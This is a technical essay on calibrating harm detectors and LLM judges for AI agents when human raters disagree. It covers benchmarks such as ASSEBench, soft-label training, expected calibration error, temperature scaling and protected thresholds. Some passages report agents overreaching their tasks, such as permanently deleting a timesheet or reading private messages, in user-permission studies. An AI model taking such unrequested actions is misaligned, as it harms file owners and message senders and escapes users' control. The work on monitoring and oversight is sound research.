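A written policy can be strict or lenient. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters with ASSEBench, a benchmark for LLM judges that assess agents. In one part of it, experts labelled 1,476 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. They flagged a record as ambiguous if the harm was borderline, if people could reasonably judge it differently, or if the log left the outcome unclear. They then judged the ambiguous records again under two rules. The strict rule counts a record as unsafe if any plausible reading of it leads to harm. The lenient rule counts it as safe unless it contains clear and direct evidence of significant harm, malicious intent or a broken safety constraint.

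In one ambiguous record, a user wants to get around a filter that blocks pirated films. The agent refuses to give links to the films but explains what VPNs and the Tor browser do. The response is unsafe under the strict rule because the explanation could help the user break copyright law. Under the lenient rule it is safe, because the agent refused the harmful part of the request and described tools with legitimate uses.

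The benchmark has 835 unsafe records under the strict labels and 575 under the lenient ones. A detector that matched the lenient labels perfectly would therefore miss 260 records that are unsafe under the strict labels, or 18% of all records. The difference would probably be smaller in an agent's ordinary work, because Luo and colleagues prioritized ambiguous records when they assembled the benchmark. It also varies with the kind of work. Under the lenient rule, the number of unsafe records falls from 89 to 37 for device control, but only from 47 to 46 for financial operations.

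The table shows the accuracy of two LLM judges on both sets of labels. The last two columns are for a version that first retrieves similar records, with their labels and a written explanation of each label.

| Judge | Strict | Lenient | Strict, with examples | Lenient, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 93.8% |

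Claude scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the strict labels but lower on the lenient ones. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the reversal is still informative. The published scores imply that nearly all of Claude's errors on the lenient labels were false alarms, while roughly three quarters of GPT-4.1's errors on the strict labels were missed harms. Both models had the same instructions for both sets of labels, so they differed in how strict they were by default. Examples labelled under the matching rule improved both models and narrowed the gaps, but the ranking still reversed. A developer who picks an LLM judge for its benchmark score is therefore also adopting the benchmark's level of strictness.

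### Deriving the share from costs

A developer who wants to use a minimum rater share can derive it from the costs of the two errors. Let q be the rater share for an action, and treat it as the chance that the action is harmful. If C_miss is the cost of a missed harm and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless action, letting the action through has an expected cost of q × C_miss and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

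q > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should block an action when q exceeds 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss for an action with a q of 0.4 is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 if the detector allows it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if it blocks it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so using a majority vote of the whole pool is equivalent to counting a missed harm as no worse than a false alarm. Few developers of harm detectors would agree with that, and Luo and colleagues state that missed harms are generally worse.

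The rule treats a 40% rater share as a 40% chance of harm. This can be accurate when raters are unsure of a fact. Suppose an agent is about to email a contract, and 40% of raters think the address belongs to the wrong client. If addresses that 40% of raters doubt turn out to be wrong 40% of the time, the share is a good estimate of the chance. Developers should check this against outcomes, since the share could be far too low if raters overlook the same clue.

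The assumption fits badly when 40% of people are certain that an action harms them and the rest are certain that it doesn't harm anyone. The expected cost may still be right, because a random user has a 40% chance of being one of those harmed, but the harm is distributed differently. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions for each user. If each action has a 40% chance of harming the user, every user can expect about 40 harms. If the actions always harm the same 40% of users, each of those users suffers 100 harms and the others suffer none. The cost rule depends only on the total harm, which is the same in both cases.

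With a threshold of 0.1, an action that is certain to harm 8% of people always goes through, because 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, which is less than 0.92 × 1 = 0.92. The share is even more misleading if the action can't harm most of the pool. When a remark demeans a group that makes up 8% of the pool, a q of 0.08 may mean that every member of that group objects.

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Jury Learning* about models that predict only what share of people would find a comment toxic. Someone who has to act on the prediction usually needs to know who disagrees and why. The cost rule works well for questions of fact, but it can't settle whether a small group's certain harm should outweigh everyone else's convenience.

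### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the designer of a toxicity classifier choose the people whose judgement it follows. They train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment. The designer specifies who should fill the twelve seats of a jury, using characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. For each comment, the program draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the averages. The designer can, for example, give more seats to women for comments about #MeToo. The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

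They asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. About three quarters of the jurors the moderators chose weren't White, compared with about 26% of the raters behind the original data. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average. The error was 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, so information about individual raters improved predictions more than information about their groups, as in the studies of demographics above.

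Predicted votes make poor calibration labels, though, because the guarantee would then cover only the predictions. A developer can use the jury model to score actions, but real people who fit the jury's description should label the calibration set. If a random juror's label defines harm, a group's missed-harm rate can be at most the overall limit divided by the group's share of the seats, as with shares of the rater pool earlier. With a 1% limit, a group with half the seats has a missed-harm rate of at most 2%.

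A jury may not have more public support than experts. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but their view of a process depended more on whether they agreed with its decision than on who had made it. These results modestly support expert rulings, but they also suggest that people will tend to reject a standard when they disagree with its results, whoever sets it.

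### Who has standing when an agent acts

An agent's action can affect several people differently. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder deletes a file. The person who assigned the task may be pleased, but the colleague who owns the file has lost it, and a client whose records it contained may have lost them too. The developer has to decide which of these people have standing, meaning that their objection can make the action count as harmful.

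The person who gave the task has the strongest claim to decide what counts as harm when only their own money, time and files are at stake. Asking them is harder than it seems, because users disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or denied every action. A second group ruled only on the actions that a model passed to them, which included all seven. A third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

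One of the seven actions was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. In the group that decided every action, 35% approved it, as did 36% of the group with model review. Among people whose own rule had sent the decision back to them, 59% approved. Others in the group with their own rules never saw the request because their rule had already settled it, but even if all of them had refused, the approval rate would have been 49%. The share of raters who call the same deletion harmful could therefore range from about 40% to 65%, depending on how the question reached them.

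The standing rules settled little in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 40% of out-of-task actions, while the people who decided every action blocked 60%. In 56 cases, participants had to decide on a kind of action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them. Whether those 24 actions count as harmful depends on whether the participant's earlier or later judgement is used. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, so people may be more careful with their own files.

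Yan also separates what the task authorised from what the user wanted. Calling the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the task, but 30 of the 34 people who made a decision on every action approved the call. A policy that treats every unauthorised step as harmful would block this call.

Approval logs provide calibration labels without extra work from users, but the labels can be hard to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference, and that a refusal can mean "not this action" or "not this whole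 approach". Before using such logs, a developer should ask a sample of the users whether they had wanted each action. The detector also needs the context that influenced the decisions, or it will treat a deletion in a test folder like one on a live system.

A user's approval can't settle whether an action harms someone else. In Yan's three groups, between 35% and 74% of the people who had to decide let the agent read private messages, and the senders would have had no say. The company behind the agent isn't an obvious judge either. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and point out that one agent may combine a model, tools, data and services from different parties, so it is hard to identify who controlled a decision. They add that ideas of acceptable risk differ across legal and cultural settings.

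One workable approach is to decide whose judgement counts by what the action affects. The user's judgement can define harm to the user's own money and files. For shared files, messages and public posts, the raters should include people in the position of those affected, and an objection from either their side or the user's should count. Research on online abuse offers a precedent. Röttger and colleagues note that one project had women journalists label harassment aimed at them. Raters of an agent's actions could judge a deletion as if they owned the file, or an email as if they had received it. They would have to imagine the loss, as do raters who judge from the user's side.

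### Personal standards within legal limits

Letting each user set their own standard avoids imposing one view on everybody, but some users tolerate things that seriously harm others. Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization up to a Point*, studied this problem with hate speech. They trained one model on the majority label for each social media text and another with a separate output for each rater. The personalised model matched each rater's labels better, with an F1 score of 0.746 against 0.690.

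They then tested both models on 2,563 examples of explicit hate speech, such as threats against a religious group, as a stand-in for speech that is illegal under EU law.

| Model | Share of explicit hate speech caught |
|---|---|
| Majority model | 94.1% |
| Personalised model, average over all users | 84.2% |
| Personalised model, most tolerant users | 41.8% |
| Classifier based on the legal definition | 99.6% |

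The most tolerant users were 155 raters, about 4% of the total. On more than half of the texts they rated, they had chosen "not hateful" where the most common label was "hateful". But the personalised model also caught less for everyone else (86.6%) than the majority model did, so the most tolerant users weren't the only reason it caught less.

The remedy was to combine the personalised model with a classifier based on the legal definition. If the personalised model passes a text but the classifier is confident enough that it is illegal, the system flags the text. The classifier can only add flags, so if its flags always override the personalised model's passes, the combined system catches at least 99.6% of the explicit examples. The classifier wouldn't work alone, because it caught just 29% of the ordinary texts that the raters called hateful.

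The override did not make predictions much worse for users overall. When it required the classifier to be at least 90% confident, the override changed predictions on ordinary texts for 8.3% of users, matching their own labels better for 4.4% and worse for 3.9%. With a threshold of 85%, it affected 33% of users and again helped about as many as it hurt. But Moscato and colleagues chose test examples that are clearly hateful, so the results don't show how well the override works near the legal boundary, where lawyers would disagree too.

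The same arrangement would suit agents. A shared written policy would cover illegal actions and serious harm to other people, and users would set their own standard for the rest. The shared part can have an ordinary risk guarantee because all users' actions can contribute to one calibration set. A guarantee for one user's personal standard is much harder to get, because each user would have to supply at least 99 labels for a 1% limit. The raters in this study labelled 24 texts each on average, which would allow a limit of 4% at best. Combining many users' labels would limit the missed-harm rate only for a randomly chosen user, and a strict user's rate could be far higher.

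## Training and calibrating scores on every rating instead of the vote

A minimum rater share and the cost rule both require the developer to know what share of raters would object to an action. Nobody collects ratings for a new action before it runs, so the detector's score has to estimate that share. A detector trained on majority labels learns to predict the vote instead. If 40% of raters would object to a kind of action, its majority label is usually "harmless" and the detector learns to score it close to 0. The developer should block such an action under the 0.1 threshold from the cost example, but the detector would let it through.

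### Learning from soft labels

A classifier learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy. For an action with score s and rater share q, the loss is

loss = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s).

A majority label replaces q, the fraction of raters who called an action harmful, with 0 or 1. One of three raters called the deleted file harmful, so its majority label is "harmless" and the loss is −log(1 − s), which keeps falling as the score s approaches 0. The soft label keeps q at 1/3, so the loss is lowest at a score of 1/3, where it is 0.64, compared with 1.03 at a score of 0.05.

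The slope of the loss is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)). It is negative when the score s is below the rater share q and positive when s is above q, so the loss is smallest when the two are equal. A loss with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Squared error, or the Brier score, is another.

Training on individual ratings has the same target. A rating drawn at random is "harmful" with probability q, so the average loss over many draws is the formula above. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on one sampled rating at a time matched human label distributions about as well as models trained on soft labels. Models trained on majority votes did much worse, as did models trained with label smoothing, which softens every label by the same fixed amount. The ratings had to be redrawn during training. Results got steadily worse the longer each one stayed fixed, probably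 because the model began to memorise it.

Soft labels can improve calibration only slightly when there are few ratings. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) combined two hate-speech datasets with one to five ratings per text. Soft labels improved calibration slightly, but the model remained highly confident about many disputed texts. Khurana and colleagues attribute this to the small number of ratings. The softmax function they used to convert votes into probabilities may also have contributed. If they applied it to the vote counts, a two-to-one vote and a three-to-two vote both became 73% to 27%, although the majority's actual shares are 67% and 60%.

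In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025), a model trained on soft labels (the share of raters who chose each label) reflected human disagreement better than models trained on majority votes, and better than a language model that generated the labels as text. People had labelled the tweets, Reddit posts and arguments in the study for moral foundations, such as care and fairness, or for human values. The study didn't cover harm detection, but raters' own values affect the labels there too.

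*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, published in *Computational Linguistics*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Training on individual ratings or soft labels did best across its measures. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that such training also made models treat different groups more fairly in some configurations, even without a separate step to remove bias.

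### A separate prediction for each rater

A model can also predict each rater's answer and average the predictions, instead of predicting the rater share directly. The moderation juries and personalised hate-speech models described earlier work in a similar way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a simple version for HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts with three ratings each. A shared language model processes each post, and each of the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts has a separate small output layer. Each rating updates both the shared model and that rater's layer.

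Averaging a model's separate outputs for each rater gives every rater equal weight, while soft labels give more weight to people who rated more examples. With separate outputs, a developer can also reweight the raters to resemble the users, or see which raters the model predicts will object.

The drawback is that each person has to rate many examples. The HateXplain model has no output for anyone who rated fewer than 50 training posts, including new raters.

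### Expected calibration error and the majority label

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of whether scores match observed frequencies. To compute it for a harm detector, a developer sorts the actions into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of "harmful" labels:

ECE = Σ (actions in bin / all actions) × |average score in bin − share labelled harmful in bin|.

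If a bin has an average score of 0.3 and 20% of its actions are labelled harmful, the gap between them is 0.1. With more than two possible labels, researchers usually compare the probability the model gives its top label with how often that label is correct.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this measure fails when the majority defines the correct label. They imagine an oracle, a classifier that always reports the exact shares of the human vote. Its accuracy is 100% because its top label always matches the majority, but its confidence is below 100% whenever people disagree, so it counts as underconfident.

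The same thing happens in the earlier worked example, where 5% of actions are rated harmful by everyone and another 15% are disputed, with a rater share of 0.4. The first detector in the table reports the rater share, the second reports the majority label, and the third gives every action the overall average, 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.11.

| Score for harmless, disputed and harmful actions | ECE against the pool's majority | ECE against a random rater | Average distance from rater share |
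|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 |

The detector whose scores show no disagreement looks perfect when measured against the majority vote. By the same measure, the detector whose scores accurately reflect disagreement does no better than the one that can't distinguish between actions.

Baan and colleagues tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a language inference dataset in which each pair of sentences has 100 ratings of whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for a trained language model and 0.03 for the same model after recalibration. The effect would be smaller on ordinary data, because the dataset's creators selected pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

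#### Measuring each item separately

As an alternative, Baan and colleagues compare the model with the raters on each item, using three measures: the distance between the two label distributions, the difference in their entropy (how evenly the probability is spread), and whether they rank the labels in the same order. For a harm detector, the distance is |s − q|, and the last column of the table gives its average. The other two measures are less useful when there are only two labels. A score of 0.4 and a rater share of 0.6 have the same entropy, and the order of the labels shows only whether the detector agrees with the majority.

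Recalibration helped less when measured by the distances than by ECE. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, while the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer large errors, but there were also fewer items where it matched the raters almost exactly.

Baan and colleagues describe this distance as a proper scoring rule. That is true when the rater share is known, but not when the share is estimated from a handful of ratings. If 10% of a large pool would object to an action, a panel of five usually contains no objector, so the score with the smallest average distance from the panel's observed share is 0, not 0.1. Squared error avoids this problem because its average is smallest at the mean of the observed shares, so it is the safer choice for harm detectors, where small shares can matter.

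#### Keeping ECE but changing the labels

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but measure it against labels sampled from the raters' votes. They draw one label for each item, with each label's probability equal to its share of the vote, then compute the error and average it over 100 rounds. They argue that this is the overconfidence a user would experience if a randomly chosen rater supplied the answer. The detector in the table that reports the rater share has no error by this measure, apart from sampling noise.

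This answers the objection about the majority label, but it doesn't remove the need to look at individual items. The detector that scores everything 0.11 also has an ECE of zero against a random rater. ECE shows whether scores match the share of raters on average. A developer still needs the squared error or distance to see whether the detector can tell actions apart, which is why Tao and colleagues report the Brier score.

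Tao and colleagues' random draws aren't necessary for a harm detector. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) proposes a measure that compares each bin's average score with its average soft label. Random draws would give the same average label in the long run, so this measure is equivalent to theirs without the sampling noise.

Leznik tested the measure only in simulations. When labels were rounded to 0 or 1, ordinary ECE was 0.116 for a model that matched the underlying probabilities exactly and 0.040 for an overconfident one. The new measure put them in the right order, at 0 and about 0.077. When labels are random draws instead, about 51% of the labels in a bin of accurate 0.51 scores would be positive. ECE compares averages over the bin, so it would not penalize those scores, contrary to Leznik's argument that it prefers overconfidence because 0.51 is far from both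 0 and 1. The rounding caused the failures in the simulations, so single ratings from randomly chosen raters are still suitable for measuring calibration.

### How temperature scaling goes wrong on voted labels

Temperature scaling is the most common way to recalibrate a neural network after training. It works as follows:

1. The classifier produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function normally turns these numbers into probabilities.
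2. Divide all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. With two labels, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 if T is 2 and 0.97 if T is 0.62.
3. Try different temperatures on a held-out calibration set and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy.
4. Use that temperature for all new cases.

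The result depends on the labels in the third step. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which points on a plane form three clusters, and each point can have one of three labels. Raters all agree on two of the clusters. In the middle one, 70% choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label is always 1. The researchers trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then recalibrated it on more majority labels in three separate ways: temperature scaling, histogram binning (the binning method described earlier), and Platt scaling, which adjusts each logit with its own weight and offset.

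| Recalibration | ECE against voted labels | ECE against rater labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods reduced the error against the voted labels, which a developer would normally check, but increased the error against the rater labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. In the middle cluster, the voted labels don't show that raters disagreed, so the loss falls as the predicted probability of label 1 rises towards 100%. With soft labels, the loss would be lowest at 70%. If the clusters are equally large, complete certainty everywhere would give an error against the rater labels of a third of 30%, or 10%, which is close to what the three methods produced.

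Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that voted labels lead to a lower temperature than soft labels do. The main assumption is that the model's confidence in the majority label on disputed items exceeds the share of raters who chose it.

The artificial case is more extreme than their results on real models. Those models were so overconfident at first that even fitting to voted labels gave a temperature above 1. For one image classifier, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with voted labels and 3.18 with soft labels. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, temperature scaling on voted labels reduced the error against rater labels but left much of it. The usual recalibration is therefore likely to be incomplete, and to do harm mainly when it makes the scores more extreme.

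### Three remedies

The methods Tao and colleagues propose all change how the trained model is recalibrated without changing the model itself. They differ in which labels they need.

**Dirichlet-Soft** needs the share of votes each label received on every calibration item. It replaces the single temperature used in temperature scaling with a linear map that recombines all the logits, and fits the map by minimizing cross-entropy against the vote shares. Fitting the same map to only the labels that won the vote was usually slightly worse than plain temperature scaling, so the extra flexibility doesn't make up for fitting to the wrong target.

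**Monte Carlo temperature scaling** fits an ordinary temperature to individual ratings drawn at random from those collected for each item. It needs only one rating per item.

**Label-smooth temperature scaling** needs only voted labels. It measures how much probability the model gives, on average, to labels other than the voted one. It then takes that much probability from each voted label, spreads it evenly over all labels, and fits the temperature to these softened labels.

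The table shows the error against rater labels for one model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | Temperature scaling on votes | Dirichlet-Soft | One rating per item | Label-smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (everyday images) | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ChaosNLI (language inference) | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25.9% | 18.7% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
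| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 34.6% | 22.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Across all eight combinations, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55–87% compared with temperature scaling on votes, and the label-smooth method reduced it by 9–77%. The label-smooth method did worst on the second model for ISIC 2019, where the model's uncertainty poorly predicted how much raters disagreed. It also softens a unanimous label exactly as much as a disputed one, so it gives a harm detector no information about which actions people dispute.

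None of the benchmarks is about harm, and the raters in both skin-lesion benchmarks are simulated. For ISIC 2019, Tao and colleagues generated nine ratings per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. Every melanoma therefore has the same expected disagreement, however clear the picture. Real disagreement varies from image to image, and a recalibration method must work despite that variation. The evidence from CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, where Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 71–84%, is stronger because people supplied the ratings.

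*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) provides some evidence from models that rate the severity of cyberbullying on three levels, with five ratings per comment. A model trained on majority labels had an average distance of 0.318 from the raters' label distribution. Recalibrating it with a map of only 12 parameters, the number that Dirichlet-Soft would use for three labels, reduced the distance to 0.233. Adding training on the label distribution reduced it only slightly further, to 0.228.

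Part of the remaining distance is sampling error, because five ratings are only a sample of the whole pool's opinions. If there are two labels and 40% of the pool would choose one of them, even a perfect score of 0.4 would differ from the observed share among five raters by 0.17 on average.

#### Why one rating per item can be enough

On CIFAR-10H, with 5,000 calibration images, Tao and colleagues fitted a temperature of 3.17 (error 1.53%) using one rating per image and 3.18 (error 1.51%) using the full distribution of about 51 ratings per image. A single rating is weak evidence about its own image, but the temperature is one number fitted to all the images, so random differences between raters mostly cancel out.

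To fit a temperature, a developer with a budget for 1,000 ratings should usually collect one rating for each of 1,000 actions instead of five for each of 200. Each action needs a rater drawn at random from the pool, not the same employee every time. These ratings can also support a risk guarantee for a random rater, as in Monte Carlo conformal prediction with one draw per case.

Single ratings can't show how far the scores are from the rater shares of individual actions, but two ratings per action can. If two randomly chosen raters independently give labels y₁ and y₂ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), then

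average of (s − y₁)(s − y₂) = (s − q)²

over repeated pairs of raters. Averaging this product over many actions estimates the detector's mean squared distance from the rater share. A developer could therefore use single ratings to fit the temperature and a smaller set of double ratings to check the scores.

#### What recalibration can't change

For a detector with two labels, temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. A threshold chosen by conformal risk control depends only on that order, so the detector stops the same actions whether or not the developer rescales the scores first. Rescaling matters when someone uses the value of a score, for example to apply the cost rule.

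Training on soft labels can change how a detector ranks actions. With majority labels, an action that 40% of raters would call harmful usually gets the same label as one that nobody would object to, so training does little to make the detector score them differently. Soft labels give the two actions different targets. If the standard counts minority objections, a detector that separates disputed actions from harmless ones can meet the same limit on missed harm with fewer false alarms. In the cyberbullying result, recalibration matched vote shares nearly as well as retraining, but this doesn't show whether retraining would improve the ranking.

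### Using disagreement to abstain

Khurana and colleagues use predicted disagreement to decide when a hate-speech classifier should abstain. For a harm detector, abstaining would mean escalating the case to a person. Their main datasets had few ratings per text, so they found 24 people in other data who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts, and trained a small model to imitate each one. Their system, Crowd-Calibrator, combines the 24 models' predictions for a new text into an estimate of the crowd's view. The classifier abstains if its own probabilities are far from that estimate.

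Suppose the classifier gives "hateful" a 50% probability and the estimated crowd is evenly split. The distance between them is zero, so a classifier that relied on distance alone would still make a prediction. Khurana and colleagues therefore add the classifier's uncertainty to the distance, so that the classifier also abstains when it is unsure.

On texts from the same datasets as its training data, the system did about as well as the simple rule of abstaining when the classifier's confidence was low. At 90% accuracy on the texts they decided, the best version of the system could decide 69.8% of all texts and the simple rule 69.3%. The system did better than the simple rule on unfamiliar datasets. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, it had about an 83% chance of ranking a correct prediction above an incorrect one, compared with 56% for the simple rule. The improvement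 on two other datasets was much smaller. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Khurana and colleagues reported results for the group of imitated raters that worked best on each dataset.

The measures also count a prediction as correct if it matches the given label, so they reward avoiding errors, not finding texts that people disagree about. A developer who wants to find disputed actions could use the estimated crowd share directly as a score and check it against real ratings.

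### Asking language models how people will vote

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge can estimate rater shares without collecting ratings. It used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. It compared reasoning models, trained with rewards for answers that a program can verify, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each model's prompt included the raters' guidelines and a reminder to consider why people might disagree.

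The reasoning models did worse on the most disputed items, where they were closer to the human vote in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed, and on hate speech the reasoning models were closer to the vote on average. Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. In a sample of 40 items, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning models mostly assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people with different backgrounds.

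Neither kind of model predicted the disputed items well. Ni and colleagues selected items on which the minority was between a third and a half of the raters, so always guessing 50% would never be off by more than 16.7 percentage points. Every kind of model had an average error of at least 19 points, with or without worked examples. An LLM judge would have to beat this constant guess before its estimate could help a developer decide how disputed an action is.

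Small models trained on thousands of human ratings often did better than language models. On random hate-speech posts, the best small model was off by 11.5 points on average and the best language model by 13.5. On the most disputed posts, the small model did worse, with an error of 24.6 points compared with 17.0 for the language model, perhaps because the small models had learned mostly from posts on which people agreed.

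The language models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better, but how a developer asks the question is still likely to matter. Ni and colleagues either asked a model what percentage of people would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the percentage came closer to the split in human votes in 98% of comparisons on disputed items, but counting answers was better at predicting the majority. If a model answers "harmless" all ten times, it may match the majority, but the count doesn't show that 40% of people would object.

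### What a rater share leaves out

A rater share based on a small panel is a rough estimate. If n people are drawn at random from a large pool, its standard error is

√(q(1 − q) / n).

If 40% of the pool would object to an action, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.22 with five raters and 0.07 with 50. If two of five raters object, an exact 95% confidence interval for the pool's share runs from 5% to 85%. If 20 of 50 object, it runs from 26% to 55%. With the 104 raters in DICES-350, the standard error falls to about 0.05, but few developers can collect that many ratings for each action.

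These errors average out when a developer fits a temperature to thousands of actions, but not for a single action like the deleted file. One objection among three raters is weak evidence about what share of people would object to that deletion. A well-calibrated detector may estimate that share better than the three ratings do, because it can draw on similar actions.

Even an exact share of 0.4 can describe different situations. Every rater may be unsure, with a 40% chance of calling the action harmful on a given day, or 40% of raters may be certain it is harmful and the other 60% certain it isn't. In both cases, a randomly chosen rater calls the action harmful with probability 0.4, and the votes of any number of independent raters follow the same distribution. Adding raters doesn't help distinguish the two situations if each person rates the action only once, and neither soft-label training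 nor recalibration can recover the difference from the shares.

When 40% of raters call an action harmful, repeat ratings can show whether everyone shares the same doubt or the raters are split into two camps. If everyone has the same doubt and answers independently on two occasions, 48% of raters will change their label (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), whereas nobody will if there are two camps. A rater-specific model can also give a clue without repeat ratings, because it learns from ratings of other actions which people object to similar ones. Its predictions would all be near 0.4 if the doubt is shared, and close to either 0 or 1 if there are two camps.

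Real pools often fall between these extremes. In the earlier example of a divided pool, the rater share on disputed actions was 0.8 in the smaller group and 0.3 in the larger one. A score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated for the whole pool, but it is half the correct value for the smaller group and a third too high for the larger one.

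## Setting thresholds that protect disputed cases and groups

A threshold can meet its limit on missed harm on average while most of the harm it misses is disputed. In the worked example, 15% of actions are disputed and 5% are clearly harmful. Suppose panels of three set the labels, the detector ranks the disputed actions between the harmless and the clearly harmful ones, and the developer allows a missed-harm rate of exactly 1%. The detector then lets through 19% of the disputed actions and none of the clearly harmful ones. It misses 19% of the actions that a panel called harmful by two votes to one, but only 3% of those called harmful unanimously.

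In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) found this pattern in surgical videos and proved that labels from small panels tend to produce it. They also tested a threshold that separately limits errors on disputed cases.

### Confirming a safety step in gallbladder surgery

When surgeons remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, they most fear injuring the bile duct, which usually happens because they mistake one structure for another. Guidelines therefore recommend reaching the "critical view of safety" before placing the first clip. This view has three criteria, one of which is that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Xiang and colleagues studied an automatic check that analyses the video and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep verifying. The dangerous error is confirming an insufficient view, which is like a harm detector letting a harmful action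 through.

The 1,000 videos came from a public challenge and show the last 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. A video counts as sufficient if each criterion was marked as met by at least two of the three experts. An insufficient video is disputed if one of the three judged that the surgeon had reached the view. Of the 495 insufficient videos in the training data, 135 were disputed.

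The standard method sets the threshold so that, on average, the check wrongly confirms at most 10% of insufficient videos. That 10% is a share of the insufficient videos only, whereas the missed-harm rate is a share of all cases. Before downloading the labels for 300 test videos, Xiang and colleagues fixed the protocol, models and thresholds and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files. They then ran the test once.

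| Result on the test videos | Standard threshold | Protected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient videos wrongly confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| Disputed ones among them | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| Undisputed ones among them | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

"On time" means that the check confirmed the view, and not before the experts could see it.

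The standard threshold's error rate was close to its 10% limit overall but twice that on disputed videos. With only 39 such videos, the true rate could be from 9% to 37%. The protected threshold's true rate on them could be as high as 15%, so the test is consistent with a 10% limit but doesn't show that the threshold meets it. Five of the eight disputed videos that the standard threshold wrongly confirmed failed the two-structures criterion, so the errors were substantive.

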